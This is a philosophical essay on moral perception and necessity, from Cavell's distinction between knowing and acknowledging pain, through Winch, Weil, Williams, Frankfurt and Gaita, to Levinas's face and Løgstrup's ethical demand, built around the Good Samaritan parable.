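In *Must We Mean What We Say?* (1969), the American philosopher Stanley Cavell tried to say what the callous person lacks by distinguishing knowing that someone is in pain from acknowledging it. A person who tells a friend "I know you're in pain" is usually responding to her, not reporting how certain he is. Saito, in *Acknowledgment Beyond Empathy*, quotes Cavell's remark that suffering makes a claim that may go unanswered. People who encounter suffering may feel sympathy, *Schadenfreude* (pleasure in another's misfortune) or nothing.

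Cavell uses "acknowledgment" to mean the standard by which people assess any response, whether kind or not, including a failure to respond. Someone who walks past the fallen man because she is wearing headphones and looking the other way has failed to know about his suffering, and her failure is just an absence of knowledge. Someone who sees him and walks on has failed to acknowledge him, which Cavell says must involve the presence of something, such as callousness, coldness, confusion or exhaustion.

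This suggests that doubts about other minds may sometimes be evasions. Cavell writes that his own incapacity or unwillingness to read another person's body, rather than the body itself, blocks his view of that person. He was also suspicious of the wish to get inside another's mind, which he thought people often express when they talk about empathy. He thought people have to accept that they are separate from one another, and then consider how they are responding.

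Cavell allows that people can know someone is suffering and not acknowledge it, but Backström tries to close this gap. He holds that seeing someone in pain already includes concern for that person. We do not first perceive the pain and then ask whether it matters to us. When we see another person wince, for example, we may wince ourselves. Backström calls this an openness between people, and he thinks it is moral even before anyone has taught them principles. People can welcome this openness or harden themselves against it, but they cannot get rid of it.

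Some of Backström's evidence comes from ordinary behaviour. A man rushing down a crowded street steps around the lamp-posts but gets angry with the people in his way. Backström takes this anger to show that the man is still open to them and is enraged by that openness. The example does show that he has not managed to see people as lamp-posts, but it is less clear that he is concerned for them. He may be angry only because they, unlike lamp-posts, could have moved.

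### Flight, disgust and laughter

Wittgenstein's example of a primitive reaction is a kind one, tending to someone in pain, but people also flee, laugh or feel disgust without being taught to. Kronqvist points out that someone may respond to a person in pain by hurting him further, and that such reactions also help to form people's concepts of one another. She suspects that philosophers who claim merely to describe human reactions are relying on an unstated view about which ones are valuable. Remark 545 of *Zettel* gives her some support, because Wittgenstein counts both being sure that someone is in pain and doubting it as natural and instinctive.

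One reply is that children could not learn words for pain from people who only fled from those in pain. Somebody has to stay with the crying boy long enough to find the sore knee and ask, "Does it hurt there?" But a cruel carer could pay equally close attention, so this shows that children need attention rather than kindness to learn these words.

A better reply is that comforting seems to be a simpler response than mockery. To mock a man's pain, and not just his funny walk, someone has to hear his cry as a cry of pain and know that he badly wants the pain to stop. Someone who comforts him also needs to know this, but doesn't need to know anything about mockery. Mockery therefore looks like something people do with an understanding they already have. This asymmetry is real, but the mocker and the comforter share the knowledge that pain is bad for the person who has it, and that knowledge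 is not yet compassion.

### The torturer

Backström thinks that this knowledge cannot exist without compassion. He asks what it would be like to see that someone is in terrible pain and remain completely indifferent. The indifferent man may know that a pill will calm the sufferer and that a pin will make him scream, but he could learn as much about a machine, and nothing he does shows that he perceives the *painfulness* of the pain. Backström concludes that a really indifferent man would be incapable of cruelty. But a torturer wants his victim to suffer, so the suffering matters to him. Backström calls cruelty a perversion of compassion and says that the compassion is still there, but repressed.

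He is right that a sadist is not indifferent. But something can matter to a person without his caring *for* anyone, as a deer's movements matter to a hunter. A harder case is a hired interrogator who gets no pleasure from his work. He can judge when a prisoner will give up his own brother to make the pain stop, and he understands why. It is hard to argue that this interrogator doesn't know what pain is like.

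Backström would answer that the interrogator's calm is itself a way of hardening his heart. He says that nobody finds a carpenter's calculations cold, but that calculation chills people when someone applies it to a human being. That is true, but their reaction is not evidence of what the interrogator secretly feels. Also, nothing a man does could count against the theory. If he helps, he is showing compassion, and if he is cruel, he is repressing it. If he seems wholly unmoved, he has either repressed it too or not really perceived the pain. Backström accepts that no experiment could test the understanding he describes, but then he cannot also offer it as a finding about what torturers feel.

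Cavell's account explains these people more simply. The interrogator knows that the prisoner is in pain and refuses to acknowledge it. A nurse at the end of a double shift may hear a patient moan, feel nothing, and go to him anyway. Both may still have learned what pain is as children, among people who were moved by it.

### Does any single response escape justification?

Even if people could not have the concept of pain unless they generally responded to one another's pain with concern, any particular response could still be open to question. Similarly, there could be no promises if people did not generally keep them, but a man who keeps a promise to drive the getaway car still ought to explain himself.

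Kronqvist similarly accepts, as a logical point, that the sense of some ways of speaking depends on ways of reacting, but she denies that this gives anyone an ethical foundation. A man who tends another's wounds shows what kind of man he is, but not why anyone should care about being such a man. She adds that her concepts don't prevent her from seeing other people as gullible and astoundingly destructive sheep. She thinks she would be wrong to see them that way, but she can't establish this from the meaning of her words.

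Backström would say that nobody can supply what this asks for. In his view, a person cannot meaningfully assert that compassion is good, as if others might disagree, because people get their sense of "good" from compassion and similar responses. This argument has some force against a philosopher who asks why anyone's pain should move anybody. To understand his own question, he has to know what pain is and what "good" means, and he may have learned both through the responses he is questioning. But people can learn a concept from something and later use it to criticize that thing. Children, for example, learn the word "straight" from slightly crooked lines and can later use it to judge that those lines are not quite straight.

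Backström's argument does even less to protect a particular act from being questioned. The toddler's father can still ask the passer-by why she let go of the boy's hand, no matter how she learned the word "good".

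## What kind of necessity does the helper face?

When the father asks the passer-by why she let go of his son's hand, she may tell him that she couldn't just leave the man lying there. Her answer expresses moral necessity, and she may have nothing to add to it. The father could still say that she should have found someone to hold the boy first. How good her answer is depends on what kind of necessity she felt and where it came from.

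### Winch's Samaritan

Most philosophers who write about this necessity start from Peter Winch's "Who is my Neighbour?" (1987). In Luke's gospel, a lawyer who knows the commandment to love one's neighbour as oneself asks Jesus who his neighbour is. Jesus tells him the parable of the Good Samaritan and asks which of the three travellers was a neighbour to the wounded man. Winch says that the Samaritan sees he cannot simply walk by. The Samaritan responds to "a necessity generated by the presence of the injured man", a phrase that Aldrin Salskov and Strammer quote. He does not first decide that the man counts as a neighbour and then apply the commandment.

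Winch was arguing against Elizabeth Anscombe, who claimed in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958) that the moral "ought" is a leftover from belief in a divine lawgiver and makes little sense without one. According to Gustafsson, Winch held that perceiving moral necessities is logically prior to moral principles and laws. On this view, someone who had never felt that he couldn't leave a person lying in the road would not understand a law that told him to love his neighbour. The parable gives this some support, since the lawyer knows the law and still asks whom it covers.

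Aldrin Salskov and Strammer point out an awkwardness in Winch's account. Winch says that nothing intervenes between the Samaritan and the wounded man, but also that the Samaritan perceives a necessity, which looks like something that intervenes. Winch could answer that the necessity is just the way the Samaritan sees the man, not a second thing he notices. Similarly, a cook who sees a pan boiling over usually sees the need to turn down the gas at the same time. But if so, the priest must have seen the man differently, and we need to know why.

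### Weil on the power of another person

Winch, who wrote a book about Simone Weil, found part of an answer in her work. Lyas (1999), in *The Interval of Hesitation*, lists "the hesitation before others" among the subjects on which Weil's work challenged Winch. The idea comes from her essay *The Iliad, or The Poem of Force* (Weil, 1945), in which she argues that force is the poem's real subject and that it blinds people who imagine they can handle it.

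Weil contrasts force with a more ordinary power. *The Iliad, or The Poem of Force by Weil*, a philosophy blog post, quotes her remark that anyone near us "exercises a certain power over us by his very presence". People step aside for a stranger on the road differently than they step around a signboard, and they move about a room differently when they have a visitor. A man who possesses enough force no longer feels this power. Autonomies quotes her as saying that nothing in the people around him can put "between the impulse and the act, the tiny interval that is reflection".

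Weil therefore seems to need an interval where Winch says there is none. The two can agree if they are talking about different impulses. The Samaritan's impulse is to continue his journey, and the sight of the wounded man interrupts it. Once he has stopped, he may need no further thought before he helps. Weil's comments on the parable in *Waiting for God* fit this reading. She says that the people who pass the body in the ditch scarcely notice it, and a few minutes later do not know that they saw it. One man stops and turns his attention to it, and everything he does afterwards follows automatically from that moment of attention.

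According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone Weil (1909—1943)*, attention for Weil means caring for other people as they are, and not as a means or an obstacle to any end of one's own, including one's own moral perfection. A Samaritan who stopped because he wanted to become a better man would not be attending to the wounded man. Attention is also frightening, because it requires people to accept, according to *Compassion consolation and the sharing of attention*, that everything they most identify with themselves is at the mercy of mechanical necessity. The Samaritan has to admit that robbers could have done the same to him.

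Weil did not expect many people to respond as the Samaritan did. *The Supernatural* (1992), a paper on Winch's book about her, says that she called certain exceptional actions supernatural because most people, most of the time, cannot do them. She was especially struck by people who refrain from killing or enslaving an enemy who has grievously harmed them and is now at their mercy. If she is right, people who pass by are usually unable to help, and the Samaritan is remarkable because he is instead unable to pass by.

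Weil's account explains why the helper hesitates better than it explains why he helps. An embarrassed pedestrian also breaks his stride when he sees a man on the ground, but then he looks at his phone and hurries past. He felt the power that Weil attributes to another person's presence, and it led him to leave instead of help.

### Character, will or the other person

Philosophers outside the Wittgensteinian tradition have also tried to explain what "I must" and "I can't" mean when nothing physical prevents the person from doing otherwise. In "Practical Necessity" (1981), Bernard Williams distinguished "must" from "ought". A person who concludes that she must do something has found that it is her only option, not just the best of several, as she would if she concluded that she ought to do it.

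Williams thought that a person's character shows as much in what she cannot treat as an option as in how she chooses among her options. People tend to assume that her options are settled before her character comes into it. Two women might both kneel beside the fallen man, one after considering whether to step over him and the other without the thought ever coming up. Most people would say that they are different sorts of women, even though they do the same thing.

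In "Moral Incapacity" (1993), Williams distinguished moral incapacity from an ordinary psychological block. Someone with a horror of blood may try to press on a wound and fail. A man who says he couldn't betray his friend isn't predicting that he would try and fail. If he tried, he would very likely succeed, which would show that he had been able to do it after all. Williams also held that a person must be able to express a moral incapacity in deliberation, by thinking about what the act would involve. The necessity comes from how the agent's character responds to the facts, and he discovers it as much as he decides on it.

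Williams can say that the passer-by is thinking about the man when she kneels, so his account need not make her self-absorbed. Her character explains why thinking about him leaves her only one course. A more serious problem is that Williams's necessity has no special connection with other people's needs. He accepted that someone can reach an unconditional "must" out of prudence, devotion to art or sheer self-assertion.

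In "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), Harry Frankfurt located the necessity in the will and called it volitional necessity. His model was Martin Luther's reputed declaration that he could do no other. Luther was able to recant, but he could not bring himself to want to, and he did not wish to be someone who could. Frankfurt contrasted him with an unwilling addict, who also finds that he cannot do otherwise but fights the desire that moves him and experiences it as an alien force.

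A later example of Frankfurt's is closer to compassion. A mother thinks carefully about whether to give up her baby for adoption and decides that it would be best to do it. When the moment comes, she finds that she can't. She still accepts the arguments for adoption, but she has discovered how much she cares about the child, and this caring limits what she can will. Frankfurt does not claim that her inability shows what is right, and the baby might well have been better off with the other family. He also discusses Lord Fawn, a character in Trollope who means to question a steward about his fiancée's conduct with another man but finds that he can't, because of his gentlemanly feelings, though his necessity may well be mostly snobbery.

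Raimond Gaita, an Australian philosopher influenced by Winch and Weil, denies that moral necessity is a case of anything more general. Nykänen (2014), in *Wittgenstein and Psychoanalysis*, reports Gaita's view that it is *sui generis* and can be explained only by pointing to cases of moral understanding. Gaita does not think it is a peculiar feeling either. By the "internality of feeling and moral response", he seems to mean that the feeling is part of understanding the situation and does not merely accompany it. For Gaita the necessity comes from the other person. He connects it with remorse, in which having wronged someone shocks the wrongdoer into recognising that person's reality.

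Nykänen complains that *sui generis* is no help until someone says what it means, and that until then it is "just a metaphysical claim". The complaint has some force, because a philosopher can call anything irreducible without explaining it. But calling this necessity *sui generis* does have consequences. Suppose that the passer-by gradually became callous, until she could step over an injured man without a thought. On Williams's analysis she would have lost a moral incapacity, and on Frankfurt's she would have stopped caring. Gaita can add that she would also have stopped *seeing* something, because the man on the pavement would be as important as before. Most people would describe her this way, and she probably would have too before she changed.

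The three analyses conflict less than they seem to. Williams and Frankfurt explain why this particular woman finds only one course open to her, while Gaita discusses what it is that she finds. Winch moved between these two questions. In an earlier essay, reprinted in 1972, he discussed Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, in which Captain Vere condemns to death a sailor he believes to be innocent before God, because naval law requires it. Winch said that he would have found this morally impossible, but he did not conclude that Vere was wrong, since each man finds out something about himself when faced with the same arguments.

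Nykänen (2026), in *Conscience, Love and the Difficulty of Morality*, objects that this account leaves out the person acted on. He asks whether what one has done to another person can really be right or wrong depending on what one finds out about oneself. That is a fair question about what was done to Billy Budd. By 1987 Winch held that the injured man's presence generates the necessity, which gives the victim the role that Nykänen says is missing. But two travellers can still feel opposite necessities in front of the same injured man.

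### The priest's excuse

Howard Mounce objected in 2011 that the priest and the Levite might have spoken of necessity too. Aldrin Salskov and Strammer quote the words he gives the two men: "I can't help him. I must get away." If both sides can say "must", we can't tell from the word which of them is right. Mounce concludes that we need a criterion that anyone can apply from outside, and he finds it in the divine law. According to Gustafsson, Mounce thinks that Winch's view leads to an intolerable relativism, and that the parable makes sense only if the moral law has a fixed meaning before the story begins.

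Mounce is right about the word "must", but the law does not solve his problem as neatly as he suggests. The lawyer knows the commandment and still asks what it means. The priest may even have been obeying a law, since some commentators suggest that he was afraid of touching a corpse, which the law of Moses forbade priests to do except when a close relative had died. To understand why he should have taken that risk, one has to see that a man bleeding by the road matters more than a priest's ritual purity, and no list of laws can show this to someone who doesn't see it. Gustafsson sensibly concludes that neither principles nor sensibility comes first, since each makes moral sense only through its interaction with the other. For example, the commandment can make a callous traveller reconsider, and encountering a wounded man can help him understand what the commandment means.

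D. Z. Phillips had raised a different difficulty in 1989. Winch used Wittgenstein's "attitude towards a soul" to explain the Samaritan's reaction, but people who have that attitude may also respond to one another with hesitation, anxiety, irritation, embarrassment or indifference. If helping were simply part of seeing someone as a human being, the priest, who did not help, could not have seen the man as one, and there is no reason to believe that. Phillips thought that Winch had turned a supernatural virtue into a natural reaction. He said people can recognise what the Samaritan did as goodness because Jesus showed it to them. This is close to Weil's view, but it is hard to believe that nobody recognised such goodness before the first century, since Mencius's listeners could already see that somebody ought to catch the child.

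Gustafsson shares the worry about variety but draws a secular conclusion from it. He asks whether we would lose anything by saying that the travellers differed only in how they *acted* and making no claims about what they saw. His reluctant Samaritan, who curses his luck, sees the same frightening and inconvenient scene as the priest. Halfway through, the Samaritan recites "Thou shalt love thy neighbour as thyself" to himself. He wonders whether he will do more harm than good, since he is not a doctor, but helps in the end. Gustafsson finds him easier to relate to than a man who never wavers, and asks why purity should matter so much.

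Lars Hertzberg had already given one answer in "On Being Neighbourly" (2002), a response to Phillips. He accepts that people react in many ways, but he denies that the parable is about what most people do, or even about what the priest and the Levite did. A reader who takes it seriously has to ask what *he* will do the next time he meets someone in distress, and statistics about other travellers will not help him answer. This explains why the parable ends with an instruction to go and do likewise. It does not answer Mounce, though, because a reader who asks this may sincerely find that he must get away.

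### Does "must" imply temptation?

Philip Strammer thinks both sides of this argument have concentrated on the wrong thing. He says that calling the Samaritan's goodness a response to perceived necessity risks distorting it, and he prefers Kierkegaard's phrase "purity of heart". By this Kierkegaard meant an undivided will, which a person lacks if they do good partly for a reward or partly from fear.

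Aldrin Salskov and Strammer develop this into an argument about the word "must". They say that a person feels she must do something only when she has already felt some pull towards not doing it. So if Gustafsson's Samaritan helps because he knows it is right and this knowledge overcomes his wish to leave, the wish to leave is part of his response. They call him half-hearted because he is guided partly by his own troubles or his own virtue, and not only by the wounded man's predicament, as a wholehearted Samaritan would be. They also object to Gustafsson's appeal to what readers can relate to, pointing out that a neo-Nazi may relate to the racist musings in his grandfather's diary without this making the grandfather good.

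Kant had made a similar observation in the *Groundwork*, where he said that "ought" is out of place for a perfectly good, or "holy", will because such a will already wants what the moral law requires. Only beings who might do otherwise experience the law as a command. Yet Kant thought that a holy will *necessarily* wills the good, even though it doesn't feel this as a constraint. Similarly, it may be impossible for the Samaritan to leave even though he never thinks "I must stay".

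The claim that "must" always shows that the speaker is tempted to do otherwise also seems false of ordinary speech. People often say it in response to what someone else wants or suggests. A woman talking at a neighbour's gate hears her baby cry and says, "Sorry, I must go." She isn't tempted to stay. She says "must" because the neighbour is in the middle of a story. Similarly, the passer-by says "I couldn't just walk past" because her friend's question raised the possibility of walking past.

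Hesitation about *whether* to help is not always a temptation either. Aldrin Salskov and Strammer call such hesitation a temptation only in situations like the one in the parable, where nobody else needs the Samaritan. Nykänen goes much further and argues that a moral problem arises only when someone is inclined to wrong another person and does not want to know it. His example is a parent who wonders whether it is right to pressure her daughter into studying law instead of art. She weighs the pros and cons, decides that it is for the girl's own good, and concludes that she "must". Nykänen says that her real problem is her loveless use of power, and that the weighing helps her avoid facing it.

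This describes the parent well, and many people will recognise themselves in her. But it does not fit a nurse at a road accident who can treat only one of two injured people. She may love them both wholeheartedly and still have to think hard about whom to leave. The passer-by with the toddler faced a smaller version of the same choice. If she had stood at the kerb for a second, wondering whether to let go of the boy's hand, she would have hesitated out of concern for him.

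Aldrin Salskov and Strammer are more convincing when they separate goodness from successful action. Their frightened Samaritan, whose earlier attempt to help had ended in a death, might beg other travellers to help, run to Jericho to fetch someone, or pay a good deal of money for help. He turns away only when none of this is possible. The example ties goodness to action more closely than they sometimes suggest. We believe in his grief because we know that he would have done something if he could. If he had walked past a healthy porter without asking for help, his lifelong sadness would look more like self-pity.

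They do leave a role for moral necessity, but mainly for someone who witnesses the help. Someone who watches the wholehearted Samaritan may realise that in the same position he would have to help, even though the Samaritan never thought of it as something he had to do. Gustafsson's struggling man could learn from the Samaritan what he must do, and so get partly free of his excuses.

### Gaita's nun

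Gaita was such a witness. As a student in the 1960s, he worked on a ward in a psychiatric hospital whose patients the staff judged incurable. Their friends, wives, children and even parents had long ago stopped visiting. Many of the psychiatrists and nurses treated them brutishly. Gaita admired the few psychiatrists who worked devotedly for the patients and spoke of their inalienable dignity. One day a nun came to the ward, and he noticed how she spoke to the patients, her facial expressions and the way she held her body. Cordner (2026), in *Raimond Gaita's Nun and Unconditional Love*, says that what Gaita saw marked his life and his philosophy.

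Gaita wrote that even the good psychiatrists were condescending compared with the nun, and so was he. They had sincerely professed that the patients were their equals, but she showed that in their hearts they did not believe it. He said that the purity of her compassion left no room for him to speculate about whether it was justified, and that the quality of her love "proved" that people should treat these patients without condescension. He did not attribute this to her virtues or to any good she achieved. Gaita himself came away with a sense of what people must do, but he does not report that the nun felt any necessity.

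Cordner thinks that Gaita's talk of equality misdescribes what happened to him. If the patients had turned out to be "our equals", Gaita would have kept his old idea of what makes a person valuable and applied it to more people. But he had connected that value with work, friendship, achievement and the other things that give sense to a life, and the patients seemed to have lost them all. To see the nun's love as fitting, he had to accept that those things were not the source of anyone's deepest value, including his own. So the encounter changed his view of himself as well as of the patients. Cordner adds that the nun did not seem to find any of this wonderful, and that a little of Gaita's condescension remained as long as he marvelled that such people could be precious.

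Aldrin Salskov and Strammer are also suspicious of the marvelling. Gaita says that the most natural way to describe what the nun revealed is to call every human being sacred, but that only a religious person can seriously say so. He thinks secular substitutes such as "inalienable rights" and "unconditional respect" lack the word's power. Aldrin Salskov and Strammer reply that he could not find "sacred" more powerful unless he already understood what it meant morally. They also say that the nun was thinking about the patients, not about sacredness or dignity. If only saints could love as she did, other people could admire her love without having to ask why they don't love like that themselves.

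A harder question is whether her love shows that the patients have this worth or takes it for granted. Jeff McMahan argued in 2005 that on Gaita's view people confer moral status on one another by caring, when it ought to depend on objective features of those they care about. Frankfurt accepts something like the idea that caring confers worth. He says that his children are valuable to him because he loves them, and that he does not love them because he has noticed their value. If caring does confer worth, the result is bad for the patients, because they lost worth when their families stopped caring and visiting, and got some back only when the nun arrived.

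Cordner rejects both options. He borrows the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's description of a child who feels that his mother loves him simply "because I am". The child feels that she is affirming a value he has. He doesn't think that her love made him valuable or that he earned it with some quality. Cordner thinks that Gaita saw the patients receive the same kind of love. He also uses the comparison against Gaita's claim that a mother's love for a vicious criminal son could not reveal the son's worth if saints had not first shown impartial love to criminals. Cordner grants that saints may have made it easier for onlookers to understand such a mother, but he sees no reason to think that the son's worth, or the child's experience of being loved, depended on them.

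The child's experience is good evidence of what love is like to receive, but a child can feel precious without having any view about what makes him so. And some features of the patients surely matter. If the nun had shown the same tenderness to shop-window dummies, Gaita would not have discovered that dummies are precious. He could learn from her love because the patients were living people who could be lonely, frightened or comforted, and he knew this before she came. McMahan is right to that extent, but he would be wrong to infer that Gaita learned nothing, because Gaita had been treating these facts as less important than a person's capacity for work and friendship. A witness can see from her love that such love requires little more than somebody to love.

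### Compulsion and prejudice

The priest still can't tell from this whether to trust his own "I must". Moral necessity is fairly easy to distinguish from compulsion. A man who washes his hands forty times a day keeps washing them when he knows they are clean, and he usually wishes he could stop. The passer-by has no such wish, and she would get up if she noticed the camera across the road. Her friend can tell from this, without asking for her reasons, that she was not acting under compulsion. But the friend is still relying on the passer-by's responsiveness to reasons.

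Prejudice is much harder to detect, because a prejudiced person can pass all these tests. Nykänen mentions communities in which a father who kills his daughter for honour counts as acting morally. Such a father may feel that he has no choice, endorse what he does and despise himself for any weakness. He fits Frankfurt's description as well as Luther did. He may even be wholehearted. Kierkegaard would deny this, since he held that a person can wholeheartedly will only the good, but on that view we have to know what is good before we can say who is wholehearted.

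Nykänen's explanation is that the father is afraid of shame, and that the language of honour hides this fear from him. This is probably true of many such fathers. But the father can give the same kind of explanation in reverse. He can say that his pity for his daughter is a temptation, and that those who yield to it are hiding their cowardice behind the word "love". We cannot tell which necessity is the disguise from how the two feel.

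Saying that the Samaritan's "must" comes from the other person distinguishes it well from the father's "must" of honour, since the father is thinking about what the neighbours will say. It distinguishes it less well from the response of the pedestrian who smells drink on the fallen man and finds that he can't go near him, because the man's presence produces this "can't" just as directly as it produces the passer-by's "must". Replying that the pedestrian isn't really attending to the man helps only if one can say what he has missed, which is that the man is hurt.

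Nykänen reports that Gaita thought a slave girl was beyond the "conceptual reach" of her owner's remorse, so that the owner could not make sense of the idea that he had wronged her as he might wrong a white woman. Nykänen answers that the owners knew perfectly well that their slaves were human, and that as Christians they denied it to avoid having to love them as neighbours. The history supports Nykänen, as does the elaborate trouble that slave owners took to justify themselves. But on either account, an owner who waited to feel a necessity before acting would never have acted. He needed to think about what he was doing to her, or to listen when somebody told him.

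Winch's defenders can reply that no neutral test exists. Hertzberg stresses Winch's view that a person's understanding of the situation is already moral, so an argument will not help a man who doesn't see why the girl's suffering matters. This is often true, and it is a good objection to Mounce's hope for a neutral test. But a reason need not be neutral or convince everyone. "She is terrified" is a reason against what the owner is doing, even though it is neither a principle nor a proof. Without such reasons, nobody could say what is wrong with his calm or with the honour killer's resolve.

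The toddler's father is therefore entitled to more than "I couldn't leave him there." He learns from those words that she was not being careless with his son, but to decide whether she was right, he also needs to know how badly the man was hurt and how close the boy was to the traffic.

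## Can another person's need bind us by itself?

If moral necessity is only what each traveller finds in himself when he meets the wounded man, the man's need binds the Samaritan but perhaps not the priest. The Lithuanian-born French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas (1905–1995) and the Danish philosopher and Lutheran theologian Knud Ejler Løgstrup (1905–1981) held that another person's need makes a claim on whoever meets it, before any rule, agreement or choice. On their view, the wounded man has a claim on both travellers, whether or not they feel it. Løgstrup called this claim the ethical demand. Both philosophers drew on phenomenology, which tries to describe experience as people live it, before they theorise about it.

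### Levinas and the face

"First philosophy" is the traditional name for the inquiry on which all the others depend, usually metaphysics or theology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas*, Martin Heidegger gave this role to the question of being, and Levinas gave it to ethics. Levinas was describing what happens when one person meets another, rather than proposing new duties, and he thought that the rest of philosophy relies on this encounter. Someone who asks what exists, or what counts as a good reason, is already talking to somebody. For Levinas, talk begins when another person addresses me and I respond, so I owe someone an answer before I have a theory about anything.

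In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), Levinas calls what addresses me "the face". He means the other person as someone who can always say more than I expect, not the eyes and nose, which anyone could describe or photograph. A passer-by may have assumed that a fallen man was drunk, but when the man looks up and speaks, he may say something that doesn't fit that assumption.

Levinas describes this person as below me, because he is destitute and needs what I have, like the stranger, the widow and the orphan of the Bible, but also above me, because he calls me to account. His face means "Do not kill me", even if he is silent and too weak to stop me. Levinas says that I then feel shame, because my freedom no longer seems to justify itself. The passer-by needed no excuse for walking to the shops before the man fell, but now she would need one, and nobody else can give it for her.

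This responsibility comes before any choice. Unlike a babysitter, who is responsible for a child because she agreed to look after him, the passer-by has made no agreement. By the time the passer-by wonders whether to get involved, the man has already addressed her, and even walking away would be an answer.

Levinas says that the encounter happens in our bodily sensibility, before we think, but he isn't claiming that people help by reflex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may welcome the other person or try to get him out of the way. It also quotes François-David Sebbah's remark that the imperative to respond "in no way arises from a psychological process of empathy". Even if psychologists found that most pedestrians felt nothing when they passed someone in need, Levinas could still say that those who walked past had refused that person.

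This protects him from counterexamples, but it also makes his account hard to support. Suppose a man says he has often passed beggars and never noticed a command. Levinas could ask why he crosses the road to avoid them, but the man may not cross the road at all. In that case, a description of what other people experience gives him no reason to think he has missed something.

### The third party

The passer-by was holding a toddler's hand, so there is a third person in the scene. Levinas calls anyone else who has a claim on me "the third party". He says that all of humanity looks at me through the other person's eyes, so I can't treat the man in front of me as if he were the only one who needed me. This raises questions of justice, such as what is fair and who should make up for a wrong. In *Otherwise than Being* (1974), Levinas says that the third party makes it necessary to compare people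 who are incomparable when met face to face.

A nurse who can treat only one of two injured people has to compare them by asking who is bleeding faster and who is likely to survive without her. Her answers are reasons for treating one person first, and she owes those reasons to the person she leaves. On Levinas's view, she needs such reasons because she is responsible to both people, so justice depends on responsibility and also limits it.

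However, it is hard to exclude reasons even when only two people are present. The nurse with a single casualty still has to judge whether moving him will damage his spine. Third parties are also nearly always involved. Gustafsson's reluctant Samaritan was alone on the road with the wounded man, but his family was waiting at home.

Levinas also says little in *Totality and Infinity* about how to make the comparison. He turns from the State to the family, where a father calls each child to serve its brothers and sisters. Gillian Rose objected that his account lacks the social and political institutions that would connect responsibility for one person with responsibility for everyone. A hospital's rules for deciding whom to treat first are a modest example of such an institution.

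His account has a worse problem when the other person is dangerous. According to an essay published by Mondes Francophones, Levinas holds that I am "hostage to the other" even when the other persecutes me, and that more is required of me than of anyone else. Suppose a woman's husband beats her and then begs her to stay because he can't cope alone. His need is real, but an ethics that places him above her because of it seems to give her a reason to stay in danger. If he also threatens their children, she has to consider them. Levinas also allows that justice can protect her, since she is one of the others whom everyone else must consider. But she should be able to leave for her own sake, even if no one else needs her to.

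### Løgstrup and trust

Løgstrup was a pastor before he became a professor at Aarhus in 1943. His book *The Ethical Demand*, published in 1956, begins with trust. A tourist trusts a stranger when he asks the way to the station and walks off in the direction the stranger points. Children could not learn to talk if they began by suspecting everyone who spoke to them. People who trust others make themselves vulnerable to rejection as well as to lies. A girl who shows her father a drawing and gets a grunt may feel that he has rejected her and not just the drawing.

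Løgstrup concludes that we nearly always hold something of another person's life in our hands, which can range from a passing mood to whether the person lives. This gives us power over them, and we have to use it either for their sake or for our own. The ethical demand is to use it for their sake, in whatever way serves them best.

Løgstrup calls this demand silent, radical, one-sided and unfulfillable. It is silent because it is not the same as anything the other person says or expects. Martin, in *Løgstrup's Unfulfillable Demand*, varies the parable so that the wounded man is unconscious and can't ask for anything. The Samaritan should still help him. A sufferer who does speak may also ask for the wrong thing, as a gambler does when he begs his brother for another loan.

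The demand is radical partly because the helper must act unselfishly and decide for himself what the other person needs, without relying on custom. Løgstrup adds that the person in need has no right to make the demand. Stern (2017) explains in *A Gift or a Given?* that Løgstrup thinks people can claim rights only under a shared law, morality or convention. A hospital patient can claim a doctor's attention because such norms exist, but nobody arranged for the wounded man's life to depend on the Samaritan.

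Løgstrup uses "one-sided" to mean that a helper can't demand anything in return. He defends this by saying that life is a gift. A doctor who wants a favour before she treats a neighbour did not earn her parents' care or her capacity for hard work, even if she worked hard for her skills. Stern suggests that she need not believe in a divine giver to see the point. She has debts that she can never repay, so she is in no position to refuse help to people who can't repay her. This argument undermines her demand for a favour, but it doesn't explain why she has to help. Løgstrup has to appeal to the neighbour's dependence on her to explain that.

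### When the demand comes too late

Løgstrup calls the demand unfulfillable because he thinks it requires love, or care for the other person for his own sake. Someone who loves her friend and sees that he is ill simply looks after him. If she has to tell herself that she ought to, her care has already faltered. She can still do everything she should for him, but she can't make it true that she never needed telling. So Løgstrup thinks people feel the demand *as* a demand only when they have failed to meet it.

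In his later work, beginning in 1968, Løgstrup wrote more about the spontaneous care that has failed in such cases. He called trust, mercy, hope, love and openness of speech "sovereign expressions of life". He never gave a final list, and Vēvere's *Radical Demand and Spontaneity in K. E. Løgstrup's Phenomenological Ethics* includes forgiveness. These expressions are "sovereign" because people do not invent them or decide that they should exist. A person can choose to lie, but she did not make openness the normal purpose of speech.

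Løgstrup thinks a further purpose spoils mercy. If a politician relieves the poor to prevent riots, the poor may be just as well fed, but Løgstrup would say that he has replaced mercy with indifference to their suffering. A merciful person still has a purpose, which is to stop the suffering, and may think hard about how to do it. Løgstrup excludes only purposes for which the sufferer is a means.

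Darwall, in *Beyond the Ethical Demand (Book 1); and, Concern for the Other*, retells one of Løgstrup's examples, in which two secret policemen, one brutal and one charming, question a woman about her husband. She knows that both are dangerous, but she has to keep suppressing an urge to talk to the charming one as she would to anyone else. Løgstrup takes this urge to show how deeply openness belongs to speech. The example also shows that it can be wrong to follow a sovereign expression of life, since her husband's life may depend on her lying.

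Another example comes from a Joseph Conrad novel in which a ship's crew realise during a hurricane that Jimmy, a shipmate they despise, is trapped in a flooding cabin. They risk their lives to get him out without stopping to think. Later, when they have time for moral reflection, they hate him as a malingerer. Løgstrup uses the story to argue against moralising, and it illustrates well how people can think themselves out of compassion. But the crew already despised Jimmy before the storm, and they probably hadn't reasoned their way to that contempt.

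Løgstrup does argue for preferring mercy to contempt, on the grounds that life together would end if distrust, hatred and lies replaced trust, love and truth. This is plausible, but it is a reason to value trust in general, and it can't settle whether the woman should trust the policeman.

Someone who feels the demand may not have already failed. A tired father who thinks "I have to go" when his baby cries at night is still getting up for the baby's sake. Løgstrup distrusted such thoughts because he suspected that people who act from duty are admiring their own goodness. But the father can surely go because it is right, without thinking about his own goodness at all. Kees van Kooten Niekerk, one of Løgstrup's commentators, asks whether people can't act in this way, and Darwall endorses his question.

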